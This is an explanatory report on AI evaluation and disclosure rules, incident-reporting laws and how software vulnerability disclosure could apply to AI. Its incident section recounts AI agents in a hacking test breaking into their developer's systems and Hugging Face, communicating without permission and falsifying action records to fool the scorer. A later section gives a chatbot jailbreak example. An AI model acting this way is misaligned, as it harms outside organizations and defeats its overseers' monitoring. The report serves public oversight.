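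The companies are right to worry about leaks, because a training method can be worth a lot of money and an evaluator may learn about it while looking for something else. But control over publication does almost nothing to stop someone from taking a secret to a competitor, since they don't need a public report to do it. Company-owned laptops, activity logs and waiting periods between jobs address that risk directly. The trade-secret argument is stronger for secrets that would appear in the report itself, and a narrow right of redaction covers those.

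Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work.

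Even a temporary right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, so this policy is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said in September. Anthropic's reason is that a newcomer may misunderstand its systems and publish something false. It could deal with that without the power to block a report, by reading the draft and sending corrections or by publishing a reply. The public also knows least about new firms, and a company's approval of their reports will make it harder for them to build a reputation for independence.

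OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say so when the cuts are large. The November agreements with Transluce and Apollo broadly fit this description, except for the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models, which goes well beyond removing details.

Money is another concern. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the announcement that evaluations should not work this way. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire raises a similar concern because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a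 lot like contract work. It may be useful, but it deserves less weight than a report that an evaluator wrote mainly for the public.

### What the law requires

Where a law requires disclosure, the developer can't bargain it away. Four sets of rules now cover the most advanced models.

| Rules | What developers publish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators | In force since January 1, 2026 |
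| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Voluntary code, in use since August 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risk assessments and information from annual outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |

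The full California requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims.

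SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about whether its model treats older job applicants unfairly.

A developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An explained redaction is better than an unexplained one, but the developer doesn't have to disclose whether the redaction affects the conclusions, and no outside evaluator has to confirm that the reason is valid.

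SB 53 also requires the largest developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public has no right to see them. The state may therefore know about a danger in an unreleased model that the public would not learn about through either SB 53 or Transluce's contract.

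Developers that sign the EU's code send detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office but publish only a summary. They publish it only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still applies to its models.

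Of the four, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit by law. The law also covers what auditors can access, what records must be kept and what results must be published, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill. But the law calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, so an auditor could accurately conclude that a company had followed its own safety framework even if the framework was weak. Readers who see that a developer "passed its audit" might easily think that its models are safe.

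Two other states have started with the auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency convene groups to write standards. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, these measures concern who may carry out an audit and how, but don't guarantee that the public will see the results. A register would still help readers who can't judge a technical report, because they could look up whether its author is qualified.

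Governments also withhold information. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organizations on the left and the right had asked for its release. It also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, which led to fears in the UK that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models. If a government tests a model under rules it won't publish, outsiders can't know what the model had to pass.

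### What developers choose to disclose

Beyond these minimum requirements, developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each "yes." The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and their average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

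The average had been 58 a year earlier, but some of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies that the researchers added in 2025. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is better evidence than the fall, since they all faced the same questions in the same year. It suggests that companies can disclose far more if they want to. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from openness than a company competing to build the most capable model.

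Companies did worst on their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release. One question, for example, is how a developer obtained its data, such as by licensing it, collecting it from its own products, generating it with other models or crawling the web. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI had described some methods but did not make clear which ones it used.

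A company might reasonably call its data sources a trade secret. Silence about a model's effects after release is harder to defend, because competitors could not easily copy those effects, and they are what patients, job applicants and most other non-specialists care about. Like STREAM, the index grades only disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean the effects are good.

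## Incident reports

Developers disclose little about what happens after they release a model, and incident reports can supply some of the missing information. Unlike an audit, which looks for ways a system could go wrong, an incident report describes something that did go wrong. The public learns of such an event only if someone notices it, decides that it counts as an incident and tells an authority or a journalist who passes it on. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed first, and California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report anything.

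### From an event to a report

A nurse who catches a dosing tool's tenfold error might tell a supervisor, who decides whether to record it. The hospital decides whether to tell the vendor, and the vendor decides whether the law requires it to tell a regulator. An investigator looking for the cause needs the tool's version and settings, the patient's data and the recommended dose, but the hospital and the vendor may each have only some of this information. The regulator might then publish the report, publish a summary or keep everything confidential. If anyone along the way decides a caught error isn't worth reporting, other hospitals won't hear about it.

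The OECD's 2024 definitions are broad. An AI incident can result from the development, use or malfunction of a system. The harm can be direct or indirect, and it can affect health, critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a person had not prevented it. Hazards include every near miss, as well as problems such as a flaw in the dosing tool that has not yet produced a dangerous recommendation.

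Incident reports are likely to miss most discrimination, however good the reporting rules are, because it is much harder to notice than some other harms. A nurse who knows what a normal dose looks like can notice an abnormal one. But when a warehouse's software marks down applicants over fifty, each of them sees only a rejection. Finding the pattern requires comparing hundreds of decisions, as a bias test does.

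### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
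- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior

Only the last doesn't require harm. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" instead and covers far more kinds of system.

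| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The four kinds of event above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same as for high-risk systems |
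| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office |
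| What the public sees | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties that EU law sets for high-risk AI systems. The duties will apply first to uses such as hiring, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

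Both US states also set a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that report can go to the police or another suitable authority. The usual deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, counts from when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could more easily argue that it was still investigating. In both states, the countdown doesn't start if nobody at the company is looking for incidents, so a developer with poor monitoring can legally take longer to report one than a developer with good monitoring.

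None of these rules would require a report about the overdose that the nurse caught, because nobody was harmed. The EU's rules could eventually cover the software that marks down older applicants, because discrimination can breach laws that protect fundamental rights. The two states' rules would not cover it.

In California, both developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents through a Cal OES web portal. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Neither kind is available through a public records request. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see the reports, with redactions for what companies call trade secrets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have, and that the law does not protect outside evaluators from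 retaliation if they report a danger.

The public will have to rely on the yearly summary. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of agency reports. The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the state has reviewed. If the state had reviewed only one or two, it could hardly describe them usefully without revealing which company was involved.

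The experts who advised California before it passed SB 53 expected such problems. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), they warned that it is hard to define reportable incidents clearly and that governments may lack the resources to monitor the reports. The problem of definition appeared within seven months of the law taking effect.

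### Who disclosed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. The public learned about it in stages over six weeks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems, apparently using AI agents |
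| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| July 29 | Hugging Face | A technical account, with code and evidence from its systems |
| August 5 | OpenAI researchers, at a security conference | The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems first |
| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page report admitting that its monitoring had failed |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page report on how the agents behaved and why |

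When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. It told the public a day later, which would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline if the RAISE Act had been in force and had covered the event. A legal deadline would have done little to speed up the announcement, because the longest delay was in discovering that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

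OpenAI's August 5 disclosure moved the start of the incident back. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had exploited a weakness in OpenAI's testing infrastructure weeks before the attack. Three weeks after the disclosure, an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number of agents involved at roughly 700. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that there had been one or two. Part of the confusion may have arisen because OpenAI first described the attack by naming the models involved, while the investigators counted agents. A single model can run as thousands of agents at once.

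### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to analyze the records.

OpenAI limited the investigators to studying the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration between June 26 and July 13. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed them. The public would have benefited most from an outside opinion on these subjects, because they concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the models'.

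OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators stated at the start of their report that, apart from the redactions they describe in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. For example, they tell readers that some information about how the main model was trained and used is missing.

Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that companies may stop inviting outside investigators in if they find the investigations too painful, and that this pressure affected some of their own judgment calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are this frank, and the admission should make readers trust the three of them more, but it should also make readers less comfortable with letting companies decide whether they will be investigated.

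Several things remained unknown at the end of August:

- **What OpenAI's staff knew before July.** Agents had been communicating without permission since May, and OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. No outsider examined who saw those signals or what they did about them.
- **What the agents did after July 13.** They continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure, but the investigators had no records of this.
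- **The exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.** Forlini noticed that the company's report leaves them out, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on this point.
- **Whether OpenAI's own report is accurate.** The investigators had not seen it before publication and did not set out to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does mention that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them itself.

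### Why California's law did not apply

On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the attack could have qualified only as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

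KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the gap by saying that the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A better argument for the official's view is that the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The investigators found that agents had falsified some records of their actions, mainly to fool the software that scored the test, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Whether this counts is debatable, but the official gave the state's answer 16 days before either full report came out.

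Incidents at other companies also fell outside the law. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, and Reuters connected OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. KQED asked how often this happens at companies that choose not to disclose it. Outsiders can't know, because the only known cases are those that a developer, a victim or a journalist decided to make public.

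OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The simplest fix would be to require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's systems without permission, regardless of the damage. Developers would find that easier to apply than a test of whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

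### Databases built from the news

Since governments publish so little, researchers studying AI incidents mostly use collections that draw on journalism. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which has been publicly searchable since 2020. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a link to a news article. Editors then group all the articles about the same event into one numbered incident. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in news stories.

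These collections are useful for finding examples. A hospital considering a dosing tool can look up what went wrong elsewhere, and a journalist can check whether a company's "isolated error" has happened before. The totals are much less useful, because an event is included only if someone notices it, a journalist considers it worth a story and someone or something connects the story to AI. This favors dramatic events, famous companies and countries with a large English-language press. A lawyer who cites a court case invented by a chatbot is likely to make the news. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a hundred warehouse applicants, they probably won't know, so the case is unlikely to be reported.

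Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. This increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, as a headline might claim, because people may also have used AI more. If use doubled, the number of incidents per use fell by about a fifth, but if use grew by 25%, it rose by about a quarter. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which alone would raise the count.

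A common format would make different collections of incident reports easier to combine. In *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), the OECD proposes 29 items for a report, including what happened, when, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, what the system was and how people were using it. Only some are mandatory, which makes sense because a victim may know exactly what happened but nothing about the model. If California and the EU used the same items, a researcher could tell whether two reports concerned the same event. But incidents that nobody reports would still be missing, and the format doesn't include how often people use a system without incident.

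### A list, a rate and a comparison

Waymo's driverless taxis show how much that last number matters. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune covered the analysis in November 2026.

To see where such a figure comes from, suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a number invented to keep the arithmetic simple. They would have 1,080 injury crashes in 270 million miles, and Waymo, with 82% fewer, would have about 194.

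| What a reader gets | In the example | What it can tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A list of crashes | 194 injury crashes | What happened, where and to whom |
| A rate | 0.72 crashes per million miles | How often crashes happen, and whether that is changing |
| A comparison | 0.72 against 4, or 82% fewer | Whether the cars crash less than the chosen drivers |

Someone who sees only the list of 194 injury crashes might reasonably be alarmed. The list grows as the company expands, even if its cars become safer, and it includes crashes in which another driver runs into a stationary taxi. But of the three, only the list would help a cyclist find out whether the cars have trouble with bicycles.

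The rate corrects for the number of miles, but few people know whether 0.72 crashes per million miles is good. The comparison is the easiest to understand, but it also depends most on choices, which Waymo made here. It counted injury crashes and compared its cars with human drivers in similar conditions. That is fairer than using all American drivers, many of whom drive mostly on rural highways, where crashes are less frequent. Still, the human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful, sober drivers crash half as often as the comparison group, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer crashes than those careful drivers, which is still impressive.

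Even 270 million miles is too few to estimate a death rate precisely. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. A company with one death and a company with five could be equally safe. A crash rate also leaves out near misses. A taxi that drives into a construction site and hits nobody adds miles but no crashes, so the crash rate falls slightly.

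A driverless-car company that compares its cars with human drivers stands to gain from a favorable result. But US regulators require companies to report many driverless-car crashes, and the regulators publish much of the data, so outsiders can recount the crashes and try a different comparison. There is no equivalent for chatbots. If a newspaper reports ten cases of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, readers don't have a list of other cases, the number of medical conversations, or a figure for how often doctors or search engines give equally bad advice. The developer could at least supply the number of medical conversations.

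### Public reports or confidential ones

Driverless car companies must report crashes, and the public can look up the reports. Aviation is the best-known example of voluntary, confidential reporting, although it also has mandatory public reports.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

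The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now send NASA an account of anything that worried them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the people who can fix an urgent hazard, and put many of the accounts in a public database. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

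The argument for doing the same with AI is that a confidential system gets reports that a public one would not. An engineer may be willing to describe how close a test came to disaster if neither the press nor a plaintiff's lawyer will learn the company's name. Fear of publicity also encourages companies to define "incident" narrowly, or to avoid investigating something they would then have to disclose. The Hugging Face investigators' worry about discouraging companies reflects a mild version of the same problem.

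One argument for mandatory public reports is that outsiders need to know who was responsible. A bank choosing between two AI agents can't use a report of a break-in that doesn't name the agent. People whose data an intruder may have taken need to hear about it in time to protect themselves, which is why California already makes companies disclose many data breaches. Publicity also gives companies a reason to prevent the next incident. Finally, only mandatory reporting can produce a trustworthy incident rate. NASA warns that its database of voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report.

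Aviation avoids much of this conflict by treating accidents and near misses differently. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, naming the airline. NASA's confidential system is mainly for events in which nobody was hurt. A similar approach for AI would mean a public report naming the developer when a system harms an outsider, as happened to Hugging Face, and a confidential report when a company catches a dangerous failure internally. In return, the company could learn from other developers' near misses.

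Confidentiality would be harder to maintain for AI developers than for pilots, however. Thousands of flights take off every day, so a pilot's account is hard to trace once NASA has removed the details. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and anyone in the industry could guess which of them had a model escape during a hacking test in July. Whoever receives the reports would therefore have to promise protection from penalties as well as anonymity, which neither California nor New York does for developers' incident reports.

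California has adopted the aviation system's confidentiality but not its practice of publishing individual accounts. A pilot can read in NASA's published accounts how another crew misheard a clearance and avoid the same mistake. SB 53 commits the state only to publishing aggregated information, which might be no more than the number of incidents it reviewed. Within the law's limits on trade secrets and security, the state could add a short account of each type of failure and the measures that stopped it. Other developers could use these accounts to check their own systems.

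## What secure-by-design practice offers AI reporting

Software companies have spent decades working out how to report flaws before anyone gets hurt. An outsider who finds a flaw can usually report it to the maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and a numbered description goes into a public catalog. Since 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has built on this system with an approach called secure by design, in which makers, rather than customers, are responsible for a product's security and report openly on its flaws. AI developers could copy much of the reporting system as it stands. But it works best when a flaw is either present or absent and everyone agrees that it is a flaw, which is often not the case with AI.

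### CISA's three principles

CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, backed by agencies from a dozen other countries, gives software makers three principles. The first is to take ownership of customers' security. Makers have traditionally sold software, found many of the flaws later and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. CISA wants products to be safe out of the box at no extra charge, and compares security features to the seatbelts in every new car.

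The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability". A maker should publish, for example, the share of its customers who use the latest version, complete records of the flaws in its products, and what it has done to stop the same kind of flaw from recurring. The third is to lead from the top, with senior executives making security a business priority instead of leaving it to technical staff. A publicly traded company could, for instance, describe its secure-by-design program in its financial reports.

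A common objection to the second principle is that openness gives attackers a roadmap. CISA replies that attackers "are doing just fine without such roadmaps". This is a good defense of publishing summaries of past flaws, but it wouldn't justify publishing the dangerous answers a chatbot gave in a chemistry test.

For non-specialists, the first principle may matter most. Someone whose phone installs security fixes overnight never has to read about the flaws. The published records are mainly for people who check on the maker, such as corporate buyers, researchers and journalists.

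### The pledge and its results

In May 2024, 68 software makers signed a voluntary pledge to work toward seven goals within a year, according to Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers business software and asks companies to:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code
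- reduce default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product
- reduce at least one whole class of flaw
- get more customers to install security fixes
- publish a policy for reporting flaws
- publish prompt and accurate records of flaws
- help customers find evidence of break-ins

The pledge calls for measurable progress but sets no targets. A company that raised the share of customers using multi-factor authentication from 10% to 11% could report progress. CISA does not check what companies report.

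About 300 firms had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge by April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). By mid-2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. Some of their announcements were concrete. For example, Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses, said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Other signers may have published their progress elsewhere, and recent signers still had time left, so ten out of 300 is not a success rate. But a buyer couldn't use the list to compare the signers.

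The two officials who led the program, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 during deep cuts to the agency. That July, Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025) reported that CISA probably couldn't make extra investments in the program. The agency still promotes the idea, and in July 2026 it and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on vulnerability disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In November 2026 Lord and Zabierek started a nonprofit to carry on the work. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), Zabierek and Lord promise to measure the state of software security and press for incentives that favor safer products.

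### How a software flaw becomes a public record

Suppose a company sells online banking software to 200 banks. A security researcher who banks at one of them changes a digit of the account number in the web address and sees a stranger's balance.

A researcher who finds a flaw first needs to know whom to tell and whether the company will sue. A vulnerability disclosure policy should cover both. Under CISA's pledge, the policy must authorize the public to test the company's products, provide a clear place to report flaws, and let researchers publish what they found. It must also promise no legal action against people who follow it in good faith, a promise known as a safe harbor.

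In coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the maker first and the public later, often after about 90 days. This gives the maker time to write a fix before criminals learn of the flaw, and a reason to hurry because there is a deadline.

The flaw then gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of software flaws. Without a number, two banks might not realize that "balance leak" and "account number bug" are the same flaw. The record should also include a root cause from a standard list called Common Weakness Enumeration. Here, the root cause is that the software checked whether the customer had logged in but not whether the account belonged to that customer.

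Grouping flaws by root cause reveals patterns that individual reports can't. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August review of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Of these, 41.5% belonged to types that have appeared on an annual list of the 25 worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. The makers could have prevented many of them with better building blocks, such as a standard component that always checks who owns an account.

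The record usually has a severity score from 0 to 10 as well. The most familiar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), combines how easy the attack is with how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within one system, the two parts are

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

ease = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

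*C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four letters stand for whether the attack works over the internet, how complicated it is, what access the attacker needs first, and whether they must trick someone else into helping.

The banking flaw exposes private data but doesn't let an attacker change or block it, so its impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77), requires an ordinary login (0.62) and needs no help from a victim (0.85). Multiplying these four values together and by the formula's constant, 8.22, gives an ease-of-attack score of 2.835. The two scores add up to 6.43, which the system rounds up to 6.5. Without the login requirement, the score would be 7.5. This basic score doesn't depend on how many people bank with the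 200 banks or on whether anyone has used the flaw to steal information.

Finally, the company releases a fix, with a notice for the banks' technical staff that lists the affected versions. Customers whose balances were visible will learn of the flaw only if their bank tells them.

This system has serious problems of its own. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a proposal to put CISA's role in the CVE catalog into law after what it calls a "contracting fiasco" in 2025. Experts objected that CISA's September 2026 plan for better records ignored the problem of identifying the affected software and gave no baseline figures for measuring improvement (Starks, 2026, in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Zabierek and Lord think the main problem is that nobody holds makers accountable for the quality of a record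 when they create it. An AI catalog would have the same problem if developers wrote their own entries and nobody checked them.

### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

Now suppose the researcher gets the stranger's balance from the bank's chatbot by claiming to be an employee investigating fraud. The trick works in 3 of 100 attempts.

| Step | The account-number flaw | The chatbot flaw |
|---|---|---|
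| Disclosure policy | Clearly covers it | May not mention AI |
| Catalog number | One number for one product's flaw | The same trick may work on several companies' models |
| Root cause | A missing check | Could be the training, the instructions or too much access to data |
| Severity score | 6.5 | The formula has no place for a 3% success rate |
| Fix | Add the check | Restrict access to data, or retrain the model |
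| Notice | Lists the affected versions | Also needs the product, its settings and the remaining failure rate |

Many vendors' policies would leave a researcher unsure how to start reporting a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and reports that only 64% had a disclosure channel and 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. Companies that build products on other companies' models often had generic policies. Vendors could easily add a contact address and a safe harbor that clearly includes AI, since neither requires new technology.

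Researchers also have trouble finding the right form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still knew about the public bodies that coordinate software flaws.

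Long forms discourage people from reporting flaws, but short ones leave out details developers need. A flaw in Claude, for instance, may depend on the version, the mode, and whether the person used Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

Longpre and colleagues built a shared form to deal with this, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be a crime, so anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead of an upload button. For other flaws, the later questions depend on the earlier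 answers, and the reporter can send one report to several developers, public agencies and databases.

This is a sensible design, and several organizations have committed to receiving the reports. Early testers used it to report real flaws they had found, which helped the team fix confusing wording. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their form reduces this risk by not storing reports, so it can't serve as the public catalog.

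### Fixes that work most of the time

The company that sells the account-number software can add the missing check, try the attack again and be fairly sure it has fixed the flaw. The chatbot's developer might retrain the model to refuse people who claim to be employees. If this lowered the trick's success rate from 3% to 1%, a hundred new attempts might well all fail, and the developer could mark the flaw as fixed while attackers kept using it.

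Retraining can also teach a model to refuse the researcher's exact words but not a close variation, and the problem may return in a later version. A public record of this kind of flaw should therefore include the attack's success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts, and the model version. "Reduced from 3 in 100 attempts to 2 in 3,000" is more accurate than "fixed", and the next tester can check it.

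CVSS makes this worse because it has only two settings for attack complexity. If a scorer chose the harder setting because the trick often fails, the score would fall from 6.5 to 5.3, whether the trick worked half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Those are very different dangers, since attackers can keep trying.

The better solution is often outside the model. The bank could let the chatbot read only the account of the customer who has logged in. Then, even if someone tricked the model, it would have no other customer's balance to reveal. Lai and Spring similarly argue in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, that AI is a type of software, that it needs CVE-style identifiers, and that protecting the ordinary parts of a system matters as much as protecting the model.

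Root causes are most useful in AI reporting when they identify a design choice that developers can change. If the record gives the cause as "the chatbot had access to every account", developers can remove that access, whereas they will keep retraining the model if the recorded cause is "the model believed a false claim". But when the harm is in the answer itself, such as bad medical advice, there is no data access to restrict, and the developer has to improve the model or the checks on its answers.

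### The same flaw in several models

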